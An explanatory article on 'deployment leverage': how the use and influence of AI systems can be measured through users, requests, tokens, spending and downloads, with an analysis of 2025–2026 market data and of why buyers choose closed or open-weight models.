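# Deployment leverage: how market share, copying and procurement decide which AI systems matter most

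## What deployment leverage means

Deployment leverage is how much outcomes change when one artificial intelligence (AI) system changes. Any change to a system repeats everywhere the system runs. A system's effect on the world depends on how capable it is, but also on how many people use it, what they use it for, and how carefully they check its output, so the most capable system may not be the most consequential. The term is a working label with no established use in economics or AI research, though people in both fields have written about the idea.

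A more capable AI system can have far fewer users than a less capable one, as two products from the spring of 2026 show. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found many unknown security holes in software, but withheld it from public release, according to Gertz and Kilcrease's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026). Only selected partners could use it. Google's AI Overviews, the short machine-written answers above search results, reach more than 2 billion users, according to the audit *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Few people would call AI Overviews the most capable AI system of that spring, but a small fault in it would affect far more people than a large fault in Mythos.

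### Models, products and access

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. Its behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and developers usually measure and bill use by the token. Inference means running a trained model to produce output.

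Most people use AI models only through products built on them. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software. Other companies can build on a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs to the developer's computers and receive outputs. A customer-service chatbot with one company's name on it may well run on another company's model.

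A closed model is available only through its developer or the developer's licensed partners. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. This difference affects leverage because the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it for every customer, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

### Footprint, effective deployment and leverage

A system's deployment footprint is all of its uses, across every product, organisation and copy in which it runs. A developer's use of its own model inside the company belongs to the footprint as much as a public launch does. But a footprint gives a limerick and a drug dose the same weight. Effective deployment corrects for this by weighting each use by what is at stake in it and by how far people act on the output without checking. Added up over all the contexts in which people use the system, it comes to

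effective deployment = Σ (*n* × *s* × *u*)

where *n* is the number of uses a day in one context, *s* the stakes of a single use, and *u* the share of outputs that people act on unchecked. The stakes need a common unit. One workable choice is the harm that follows when somebody acts on a wrong output, with an everyday trivial use set at 1.

Take two invented systems. System A answers general questions for the public, and System B helps hospital staff with medication records.

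| | Uses a day | Stakes per use | Acted on unchecked | Effective deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10,000,000 | 1 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| System B | 500,000 | 10 | 50% | 2,500,000 |

A has twenty times the footprint of B but less than half the effective deployment. This result depends on a judgement about stakes. With the other numbers fixed, B stays ahead as long as one of its uses matters more than four times as much as one of A's.

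The sum runs over contexts because an average can hide a small share of high-stakes uses. If 1% of A's uses, 100,000 a day, are questions about medicines, with stakes of 50 and 40% of answers acted on unchecked, those uses contribute 2 million. That is twice A's previous total and enough to put A ahead of B, even though A's number of users is the same.

Leverage matters when a system changes. Suppose the developers of A and B each cut their system's error rate from 1.0% to 0.9%. This prevents 10,000 errors a day in A and 500 in B, purely because A is used twenty times as often. These counts ignore the stakes. If errors fall evenly across uses and checking catches them, the harm prevented is the change in the error rate multiplied by effective deployment. That gives 1,000 units a day for A and 2,500 for B, so the improvement to B prevents more harm. Both assumptions are generous. People tend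 to check answers that look odd, so the errors they miss are disproportionately the plausible ones.

When Google replaced the model behind AI Overviews, for example, the answers changed for everyone who searched. At the request of the *New York Times*, a startup called Oumi ran the same test of 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the hardest questions went to Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*

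The number of answers this affects is harder to estimate. Most searches bring up no AI answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* got one on 13.7% of its test queries, though on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. At 13.7%, Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year would produce about 78 million AI answers an hour, some 7 million of them wrong, and the change of model would have removed between 4 and 5 million errors an hour. Press reports of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour must be too high, because they applied the error rate to all searches. These figures are rough. Google objected that Oumi's question set, which OpenAI built, contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for, and Oumi used AI to grade the answers. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the leverage would still be very large.

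The upgrade also raised the share of answers whose links failed to support them from 37% to 56%, according to Sims in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*. Such answers are harder to check, so a new model can raise *u* while lowering the error rate. There is little evidence on *u* itself. Landymore, in *Analysis Finds That Google’s AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation*, cites a report in which only 8% of users double-checked an AI answer and an experiment in which people went along with wrong answers nearly 80% of the time. Neither figure separates trivia questions from medical ones, which the formula requires.

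### Capability, revenue and market power

Gertz and Kilcrease distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, from "transformative AI", which is defined by what it causes rather than what it can do. On their account, a system could transform the economy without reaching AGI, by automating enough ordinary work, and an AGI could change little if obstacles kept it out of use.

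Capability contributes to effective deployment, partly by opening up high-stakes contexts. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that with access to the company's restricted model, the makers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The claim comes from the model's seller, but if it is right, a few partners working on software that huge numbers of people use can amount to a substantial deployment.

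Revenue measures what customers pay, which is a poor guide to how much depends on a system's output. Searchers pay nothing for AI Overviews. A developer that uses its best model to build the next one, or an advertising firm that uses a model to target its adverts, may report no sales of that model. Revenue does affect whether a system stays in use. Gertz and Kilcrease note that Sora, OpenAI's app for making videos, went viral but then failed because the computing cost more than the app could earn.

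Market power is a seller's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. It often accompanies wide deployment, but the developer of a widely used open-weight model cannot raise the price for people who run it on their own machines. Concentration among sellers also doesn't show how many different models their products use. A useful measure of that is the effective number of systems, which is one divided by the sum of the systems' squared market shares.

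### What counts as one system

Measuring any of these quantities requires deciding what counts as one system. That could be a model family, such as everything Google calls Gemini; a single dated version, with one fixed set of weights; or a product, including its instructions and tools.

The model family is too broad a category for most purposes, since Oumi's two rounds of tests found a six-point difference between two Gemini generations in the same product. Even a dated version may be too broad, because the same weights may behave quite differently in different products. In Google's internal testing, Sims reports, Gemini 3 on its own gave false information 28% of the time, compared with about 9% for AI Overviews in Oumi's test. The tests were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but Google itself says that AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results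 first.

Suppose a developer sells one model to a bank for its chatbot, to a hospital for drafting notes and to a software firm for a coding assistant. Whether these count as one system or three depends on which parts change together. A flaw in the model's weights appears in all three products, but a badly worded instruction that the hospital wrote affects only the hospital. The best default is to treat the dated version of the model as the system, because a fault in the weights affects the most products, and to sum its leverage across the three products as separate contexts. When the fault lies in instructions or tools, the product is the system. The model family remains useful for tracking commercial success across generations.

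The rule has two awkward consequences. No single model in a product such as ChatGPT, which contains several, has a footprint equal to the product's number of users. An update also reaches only the customers who move to it, so a bank that stays on last year's version runs a different system from a hospital that has updated.

### Does deployment or the frontier decide the race?

The distinction between capability and use is also central to a dispute about American policy towards China. In *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) argue that power will go to the country whose AI spreads most widely and is most deeply embedded in commercial and government systems. They reason that most buyers abroad want something affordable that works in the local language and on modest infrastructure, so for an exporter the frontier, meaning the most capable current models, is an expensive,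 low-volume product. Competitors can study the frontier, reproduce enough of it and offer the result cheaply or as open weights. As those alternatives spread, they shape technical standards and purchasing, and switching costs (the money, time or risk involved in replacing one system with another) rise. The United States could then keep selling the most capable models but lose the rest of the market.

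The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) had made a similar argument some weeks earlier, citing China's use of AI in ports, power grids and hospitals. Kennedy's solo article *America Just Entered the AI Systems Race* (2026), published a month after the joint one, described a new US Department of Commerce export programme as a sign that Washington had begun to compete on deployment at scale.

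Muhaj and Kennedy grant that leading performance is "necessary but insufficient". Their claim about lock-in is the weaker part of their argument, because they offer no measurements to support it. The most-used model in the code editor Cursor changed nearly every month during 2025, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Ministries and power companies probably switch less readily than programmers, but that needs evidence.

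Anthropic disagrees, calling model intelligence the most important front of the competition, ahead of adoption at home and distribution abroad. Its main reasons are that better models win more customers and that frontier models will increasingly help build their successors, so a lead compounds. This view warrants caution because Anthropic sells frontier models and wants tighter controls on chip exports to its Chinese rivals. Anthropic also concedes that China could overcome a disadvantage in model intelligence through faster integration and cheap, subsidised exports.

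Sytsma (2026) tries to model the question formally in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND. In the model, two economies differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they own, and each gap can widen the others. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly drawn settings. Of the roughly 2,000 runs that ended with one economy at least 100 times richer, 96% featured self-reinforcing progress at the AI frontier. Another 4% came from reinvesting income in hardware. Two runs came from deployment alone, in which use generates learning and learning generates more use.

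The sorting rule accounts for some of the deployment view's poor showing. Sytsma counted every run with self-reinforcing frontier progress in the 96%, even if deployment also widened the gap. Runs that began with deployment usually hit a shortage of hardware as they grew, and the hardware loop drove them from then on. Sytsma drew the settings from wide ranges because data were lacking, so the percentages are not real-world probabilities. The model also assumes AI that can replace any human worker and works reliably, which removes much of the friction that Muhaj and Kennedy write about. In an online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma concludes that the frontier is the most likely route to dominance but that winning on deployment and infrastructure "may suffice".

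The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's second reason is in effect a claim about one context, AI research inside the laboratories, where models are used far less often than a search engine but each use may shape the next model. If the stakes there are high enough, that context outweighs all the others. In a forum post, Parker Whitfill doubts that the lead would last even then, because a fast follower could use the leader's latest released model to train the next one without having paid for the earlier ones. The leader's obvious response is to keep its best models for internal use, which would hide some of the most consequential deployment from outsiders. The frontier view may yet prove right about which country ends up ahead, but Muhaj and Kennedy's emphasis is the better guide to which systems' faults reach the most people now, even if their forecast about lock-in proves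 wrong.

### Four routes to a footprint

Selection is the process by which some systems gain market share and successors while others lose them, whatever the cause. Quality and price are among the causes, but a system can also spread without its eventual users comparing it with alternatives.

One route is integration, in which a company builds a model into a product people already have, often as the default that users get without making a choice. AI Overviews reached its 2 billion users this way. Another is procurement, the rules and contracts through which an organisation buys systems for its members. A single contract can give a whole civil service access to a model. Approval determines where a system can be used and by whom. A regulator may have to clear a system before a hospital can use it, and a developer may restrict a model to chosen partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026. The remaining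 route is copying. People can download open weights and run them unchanged, or make a derivative model by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), merging or compression. They can also use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs and can pass a system's habits to models that share none of its weights.

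## How deployment is counted

The formula for effective deployment begins with *n*, the number of uses a day, which no developer publishes. Companies and researchers instead publish counts of users, requests, tokens, spending and downloads. Each count comes from a different group of customers, and the leading systems differ from one count to another.

Vercel, an American software company, runs AI Gateway, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from many companies. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for only 14% of spending, while Anthropic accounted for 64% of spending, according to TechCentral.ie. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* gives the same figures for open-weight models. Those figures imply that a token from a closed model cost, on average, nearly eight times as much as one from an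 open-weight model.

### Users

A user count is the number of people or organisations that used a system at least once in some period. Developers publish these counts for their own products, and survey firms ask companies which models they have. A person who asks one question a month counts the same as a programmer who spends all day running an AI agent, which is a model that works through many steps by itself, calling other software as it goes. User counts therefore overstate the relative use of systems that many people use lightly.

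Providers' shares of users also overlap, so they can add up to far more than 100%. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analysed records from OpenRouter, a routing service similar to Vercel's, and found that the average account used more than five models and that 70% of users dealt with at least two providers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported a survey of 100 large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%, so at least 22% used both.

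Surveys also differ in what they mean by use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the research firm SlashData asked developers who were adding AI features to their applications which models they used. 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). But 51% of the teams using open models had reached production, compared with 63% for closed models. If those rates apply to the same developers, about 40% had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one, which reverses the order.

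@IT reports that 73% of teams already using closed models at large companies reached production with them, compared with 57% of teams already using open models. Business Standard's less detailed account, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, presents these figures as the shares of large enterprises using each kind of model. The figures don't show how many large companies use either kind.

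### Requests and tokens

In a request, software sends an input to a model and gets an output back. Routing services log every request, and these logs are the nearest thing to a direct count of *n*. But an agent may need dozens of requests to carry out one instruction, and a request to sort an email counts the same as a request to draft a contract.

Nearly a third of the requests on Vercel's gateway now go to decision models, which classify, score or choose between options without writing any text, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. A request count exaggerates how much computing these models do, but it may not exaggerate their effect, because other software can act on their answers directly. When it does, the share of outputs acted on unchecked (*u* in the formula) could be close to 100%.

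Token counts measure how much text models read and write, so long jobs count the most. OpenRouter and Vercel publish token counts by model, and Google has announced a total for the whole company. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, requests that ended with the model calling a tool, such as a database, made up 22.2% of requests on Vercel's gateway in April 2026 but 58.9% of tokens. On average, these requests used about five times as many tokens as the rest. Vercel puts this ratio at about 2.6, but that figure compares them with the average for all requests.

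A developer can gain token share without gaining customers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as an earlier Kimi model, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Many tokens are also repeats, because an agent typically resends the conversation so far with each step, and the provider reads most of it from a stored copy. Borri and colleagues found that these repeat reads had grown to between two-fifths and half of all tokens on OpenRouter. Models also split the same text into tokens differently, so a million tokens may represent different amounts of text on different models.

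Vercel's open-weight share covers only four laboratories that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) calls this conservative because it leaves out open models from other developers, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Vercel also revises figures for earlier months. Its July and August reports put the open-weight share of tokens in April at 11%, but by September that figure was 13%.

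### One week on OpenRouter

In the week of 5–11 October 2026, Chinese developers' models took about 48% of requests on OpenRouter, against 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, according to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that Chinese models accounted for 86.74 trillion tokens that week and American models for 18.97 trillion, out of a total of 172 trillion. The Chinese lead was about eight percentage points when measured in requests and more than four to one when measured in tokens.

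Chinese models may well have handled longer jobs, but the two national totals can't both be complete. They add up to 105.71 trillion tokens, which leaves 66 trillion, or 39% of the week's traffic, not assigned to any country. Developers from other countries can hardly account for that much, since everyone outside China and the three big American companies had less than 12% of requests.

The national totals almost certainly cover only the top nine or ten models on a platform that offers more than four hundred. The five busiest models, all Chinese, together processed 81.82 trillion tokens. That leaves 4.92 trillion of the Chinese total, just under the 5.02 trillion that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 processed in eighth place, so the remainder looks like one more Chinese model in ninth. The American total is about right for the models in sixth, seventh and eighth places. According to @IT, Mozilla's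 comparison of Chinese and American models in mid-2026 covered only the top nine.

The token figures show only that Chinese models had at least 50% of the week's tokens and American models at least 11%. Counting only the top models favours the country whose traffic is concentrated in a few of them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone had 24% of all tokens. OpenAI had 18.6% of requests but no model in the top five by tokens, probably because its customers were spread across many models.

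Ranking the models by spending instead of tokens changes the order again. Dong-A Ilbo gives list prices for a million input tokens of $4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and as little as 15 cents for DeepSeek's service. At those prices, the week's traffic would have cost about $20 million on Opus 5.5 and $6 million on V4.1 Flash, even though V4.1 Flash processed eight times as many tokens. The comparison is rough because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens and repeat reads cost less.

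The 172 trillion tokens that Global Times attributes to AI models "worldwide" are the traffic of one platform, OpenRouter. Its figures leave out services that developers run themselves, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, as Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) points out. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) preferred download counts to OpenRouter's figures as a measure of open-model use. It found that OpenRouter's selection of models and user base were limited, and that its figures were skewed towards models that customers can't get through an API elsewhere.

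Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. They compared its May 2026 traffic of about 100 trillion tokens a month with the 3.2 quadrillion a month Google had announced, and put the world total at 5 to 7 quadrillion. OpenRouter's share has probably risen since then. At the October rate, it would process about 740 trillion tokens a month, or 11–15% of the world total estimated for the spring, although that total must have grown too.

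The claim that Chinese models run 30% of "global AI workloads" looks like the same mistake. Shares like this usually come from routing services. Open-weight models, for example, had about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, according to Help Net Security. A 30% share worldwide is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Borri and colleagues. Thirty per cent of their total would be 1.5 to 2.1 quadrillion tokens a month, which is between 55% and 83% of what Google doesn't process. That would leave little for OpenAI, Anthropic and everyone else. The claim could still be right if their estimate misses a great deal of use inside China, but we can't check that with OpenRouter's figures.

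### Spending

Spending figures record what customers pay, or an estimate of it. They exclude free use and give most weight to expensive models. Vercel values every request at the developer's published price because some customers pay developers directly through their own accounts. Its figures therefore don't reflect any discounts that large customers have negotiated.

The effective price American businesses pay for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, according to figures published by Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending (Fortune, 2026). About 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses comes from the top 1% of spenders, so spending shares depend heavily on what a few companies decide.

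The market also looks more concentrated when measured by spending than by tokens. In April 2026 Google had 38% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 13% and xAI 10%, with the rest split among smaller developers. If each developer counts as one system, the effective number of systems (one divided by the sum of squared shares) was about four. By spending, Anthropic had 61%, Google 21% and OpenAI 12%, for an effective number of 2.3. By July the effective number was above five by tokens and just above two by spending. The spending figure is better for judging market power, but it is misleading about how far a fault would spread because it gives almost no weight to the cheap models that handle much of the traffic.

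Price per token is a poor guide to *s*, the stakes of a single use. Vercel argues that it shows where the stakes are, because customers pay more when a wrong answer would do them more harm. If that were true, spending data could be used to estimate *s*, which is much harder to observe than *n*. Vercel's example is back-office work, where mistakes can have legal or financial consequences. In its April data, back-office work accounted for 15% of tokens but only 5.8% of spending, which made it cheaper per token than personal assistants, with 40% of tokens and 19.6% of spending. In June it accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending, and was the most expensive work per token on the gateway. Its price per token relative to the average had risen about sevenfold in two months, and the stakes of the work can't have changed that much.

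Spending shares can move quickly. In Vercel's index of November 2026, Anthropic's share had fallen to about 32%, half its level in December 2025, while OpenAI's had risen to nearly 15%, according to Clubic. Anthropic's share was still 64% in August. The drop may reflect a change in what Vercel counts rather than lost business, since TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports that Anthropic beat OpenAI at attracting new teams in the same index. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 was the most widely used paid model, at 26%, but its Opus 5.5 accounted for the most spending.

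A provider's share can differ greatly between platforms. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, reported that Google had 13.1% of activity on its platform in September 2025 and Anthropic had 7.3% (Langfuse, 2025). Three months later, Anthropic had at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway. The two companies have different customers, and a provider's share of activity need not match its share of spending.

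### Menlo Ventures and a16z

Two venture capital firms published different estimates of how companies split their 2025 spending on AI models among developers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic 40% and OpenAI 27%. Wang and colleagues at a16z, an investor in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56%. Each firm found that the company it had invested in was ahead, which is a reason for suspicion, but the estimates could both be honest.

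The a16z survey covered 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Every company had revenue of at least $500 million, and most had more than 10,000 employees. The survey left out startups, including those that make AI coding tools, which buy very large numbers of tokens and often choose Anthropic's models. Even without them, Wang and colleagues found Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis, and OpenAI ahead in older uses such as chatbots and customer support. A survey that included startups would almost certainly show a larger share for Anthropic.

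The excluded companies could explain the whole gap only if they accounted for a very large share of spending. Suppose OpenAI had 56% of spending at companies like those a16z surveyed, and 27% across all companies. The excluded companies would then have to account for 52% of all spending if they spent nothing with OpenAI, or 63% if they gave it 10% of their spending. Wang and colleagues say that most IT spending happens at large enterprises, which makes such proportions look unlikely. But AI spending may be distributed differently. When the top 1% of spenders supply about 80% of revenue, including or excluding a few coding startups could change the shares substantially.

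The way a survey combines its answers can matter just as much. It can average the companies' percentage splits between suppliers or add up all the dollars. If nine companies each spend $1 million, all with OpenAI, and a tenth spends $91 million, all with Anthropic, then OpenAI has 90% of the market by the first method and 9% by the second. A survey may also count only payments for API access, or include subscriptions to finished products such as ChatGPT.

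The a16z figures also have weaknesses. The executives reported their own companies' spending, and the survey firm chose them from its database without random sampling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour companies further ahead with AI. They also cite a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, in which about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. The panel supports their user counts but doesn't show how the money was divided. Neither estimate is a good guide to the whole market, although a16z's is useful for the budgets of very large companies. The difference between the two isn't evidence of bias until somebody compares the same buyers and the same kinds of spending.

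### Downloads

Open-weight models can be tracked through downloads instead. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, counts how often people download each one. A download shows only that someone obtained a copy, which may never run or may serve a million customers.

Raw counts also include a lot of automatic traffic. Some software downloads a model every time its automatic tests run. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests fetch OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. They worked with Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and cleaned them in several steps.

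They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. To remove automatic traffic to old models, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. For some analyses they credited a derivative model's downloads to the model it came from, and for the rest they credited whoever uploaded the file. Among models created in the last year of the data, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%.

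The one-year rule is the most debatable step. Longpre and colleagues defend it by arguing that a better or more efficient version usually appears within a year. But organisations do keep old models running, and the rule removes their downloads along with the automatic ones. It is therefore better for measuring which new models people are adopting than which models they depend on.

The ranking also depends on the period. Across the whole record, American organisations accounted for 27.5% of the filtered downloads and Chinese ones for 6.3%. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations were slightly ahead, with 17.1% to 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals had a larger share than either country's organisations in both periods, and many of their models are versions of someone else's. Unfiltered totals remain common, such as @IT's figures of 942 million downloads for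 Qwen and 476 million for Meta's Llama by March 2026, but they are not comparable with the filtered figures from Longpre and colleagues.

The table sets the main results side by side. Most of these shares will have changed by the time anyone reads them.

| Unit | Where and when | Result | Favours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 large companies, survey published January 2026 | OpenAI in production at 78%, Anthropic at 44% | Systems that many customers use lightly | Wang and colleagues |
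| Requests | OpenRouter, 5–11 October 2026 | Chinese developers about 48%; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together 40.3% | Short automated calls | Dong-A Ilbo |
| Tokens | OpenRouter, 5–11 October 2026 | Chinese models at least 50%, American at least 11% | Long agent jobs | Calculated from Global Times |
| Tokens | Vercel, April 2026 | Google 38%, Anthropic 26% | Long agent jobs | Vercel |
| Tokens | Vercel, August 2026 | Open-weight models 56% | Long agent jobs | TechCentral.ie |
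| Spending | Vercel, August 2026 | Anthropic 64%, open-weight models 14% | Expensive models | TechCentral.ie |
| Spending | 100 large companies, survey published January 2026 | OpenAI about 56% | Large, established buyers | Wang and colleagues |
| Downloads | Hugging Face, models created August 2024 to August 2025 | China 17.1%, United States 15.8% | New models that people download repeatedly | Longpre and colleagues |

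### What the counts miss

When a company runs an open model on its own computers, that use does not appear in the token and spending figures. The payments company Stripe handles 50 million calls a day this way, according to @IT. In East Africa, farmers diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs entirely on their own devices, in fields with no network connection. Download counts may also understate these uses, since each may have begun with a single download.

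Developers' internal use of their own models is missing too, because it doesn't pass through OpenRouter or Vercel and no customer pays for it.

Cloud providers that resell models, and finished products built on them, hide which model is being used. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, was the leading chat product at large companies. A count of Copilot users doesn't show which models they used. Even the logs of a routing service such as OpenRouter don't always show who developed a model. In June 2026 the fifth-busiest model on OpenRouter was Owl Alpha, whose developer was anonymous until the end of the month, when it turned out to be the Chinese company Meituan. Before then, anyone sorting the traffic by country could not have assigned Owl Alpha's 11 trillion tokens to China.

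Developers could fill many of these gaps, because they know how often each version of a closed model runs on their own servers, but they publish only some of this information. Google's figure of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month is not broken down by model or purpose. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its model Claude into types of work, but it covers only one developer and about a million conversations over a short period, as Borri and colleagues point out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the developers of the most advanced models are disclosing less than they used to.

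The most useful disclosure would be the number of requests to each dated version of a model, broken down by type of use, with an estimate of how often a person checks the output. Developers who fear this would reveal too much to competitors could give the figures to a regulator in confidence, or publish them in broad bands several months later.

### Choosing a unit

The number of users a product has, including people who never chose it, shows how many people a faulty update could reach. Multiplying the number of requests by the error rate gives an estimate of how many errors the fault will cause. Agents complicate this estimate, because one wrong step can spoil a job of fifty requests, or a later step can correct it. Completed jobs would be a better unit for agents, but the routing services don't publish that count.

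Token counts measure demand for computing well but don't reliably show how many people or decisions a system affects. Spending helps show which developers can afford to train another model and which could raise their prices. It should be measured from actual payments where possible, since list prices leave out discounts. Downloads are the best available sign of which open models people are adopting and modifying, provided that automatic traffic is removed and there is a rule for crediting downloads of derivatives.

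None of these units measures how much is at stake when a model is used. A hospital regulator that wants to know which model matters most for patients will learn little from the national or global rankings. It would learn more by asking its hospitals which products they use, which dated version of a model each product runs, and how often staff act on the output without checking it.

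## How far capability and price decide market share

The simplest explanation of market share, that buyers choose the model with the best capability for its price, fits data from 2025 badly and data from 2026 much better. If it were correct, capability and price would decide most of a system's deployment footprint, and defaults, contracts and legal approval would matter little. In 2025, OpenRouter's customers mostly bought closed models, even when cheaper open-weight models scored higher on tests. In 2026, most tokens on the platform moved to cheap open-weight models, although closed models kept most of the spending on Vercel's gateway at least until August.

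### Cheaper, better and less used

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, recorded how many tokens each model on OpenRouter processed, and at what price, from May to September 2025. They compared these figures with the models' results on four standard benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and LM Arena, a website that rates models on conversation by having people choose between two anonymous answers.

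Closed models processed about 80% of tokens and earned over 95% of revenue, even though they cost about six times as much per token as open models and were only slightly better. On GPQA, the open models that people used scored on average 90% as high as the closed ones. In the first half of 2024, an open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model's GPQA score, and a year later it took 13 weeks.

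Open models are cheap partly because anyone can host them. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5.

Nagle and Yue call a closed model "dominated" when an open model available in the same week scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA (75% to 67%) and LiveCodeBench (52% to 46%). Qwen cost 18 cents per million input tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2, yet GPT-4.1 was used orders of magnitude more. Popular models from Anthropic and Google, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also dominated.

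In July 2025, open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Nagle and Yue let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models. It is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that openness itself deters customers.

### The $24.8 billion estimate

To put a value on these choices, Nagle and Yue went through the summer of 2025 week by week and replaced each dominated closed model with an open model that beat it. They kept the number of tokens the same and added up the difference in cost. They repeated this for each benchmark and for three ways of picking the replacement: the highest score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of the two. OpenRouter's customers would have spent between 57% and 80% less, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue then applied the median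 to the whole market for API access, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025:

forgone savings = $35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

The market size is the less certain of the two numbers. Nagle and Yue extrapolated it from a survey by Menlo Ventures, apparently treating Menlo's figure of about $8.6 billion as six months' spending. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) write in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that Menlo's estimate rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by midyear, which sounds like an annual rate. If it was, and spending kept growing at the same pace, the total for the year was closer to $10 billion and the forgone savings were about $7 billion.

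Nagle and Yue also tried two larger estimates of the market, which would raise the savings to as much as $48.3 billion. The larger one assumes that OpenAI has the same share of the whole market as it has on OpenRouter, where it took only about 8% of spending in one week of September 2025. Menlo and a16z both put OpenAI's share of companies' spending that year far higher, so this method probably overestimates the market several times over.

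The 70.6% figure has its own weaknesses. Nagle and Yue used list prices, which leave out discounts for repeat reads. They assumed that an open model would need the same number of tokens for the same work, although models can differ greatly in how many they use. They also counted a closed model as beaten if it lost on the single benchmark in use, even if it won on the other three. And some of the savings didn't depend on openness, because customers could have moved to newer closed models that were both better and cheaper.

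The $24.8 billion estimate assumes that everyone else chooses models as OpenRouter's customers do, though OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that people elsewhere probably neglect open models even more, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to experiment and makes it easy for them to switch. That is a reasonable guess about the direction of the error, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable.

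### Reasons to pay more

Benchmark scores don't measure much of what buyers care about. A closed model may hallucinate less or fail less often on long tasks, and its developer may offer legal recourse. A company may not trust an unfamiliar host with its data, or may have already spent money adapting its software to one model. If reasons like these explain the choices, buyers aren't wasting the $24.8 billion but paying it for qualities that Nagle and Yue didn't measure.

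Nagle and Yue accept this possibility, and describe their estimate as the value that buyers implicitly place on everything except price and benchmark scores. But they also think some buyers are mistaken. Some people they spoke to at organisations adopting AI believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Others feared that foreign agents could intercept questions sent to a foreign model even if it ran on local computers.

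The 2025 data can't show whether developers choose a model for good reasons or by mistake. Ignorance of the alternatives seems a weaker explanation for staying with Claude on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because the platform lists hundreds of models with their prices and publishes rankings by use.

### Enough capability for the job

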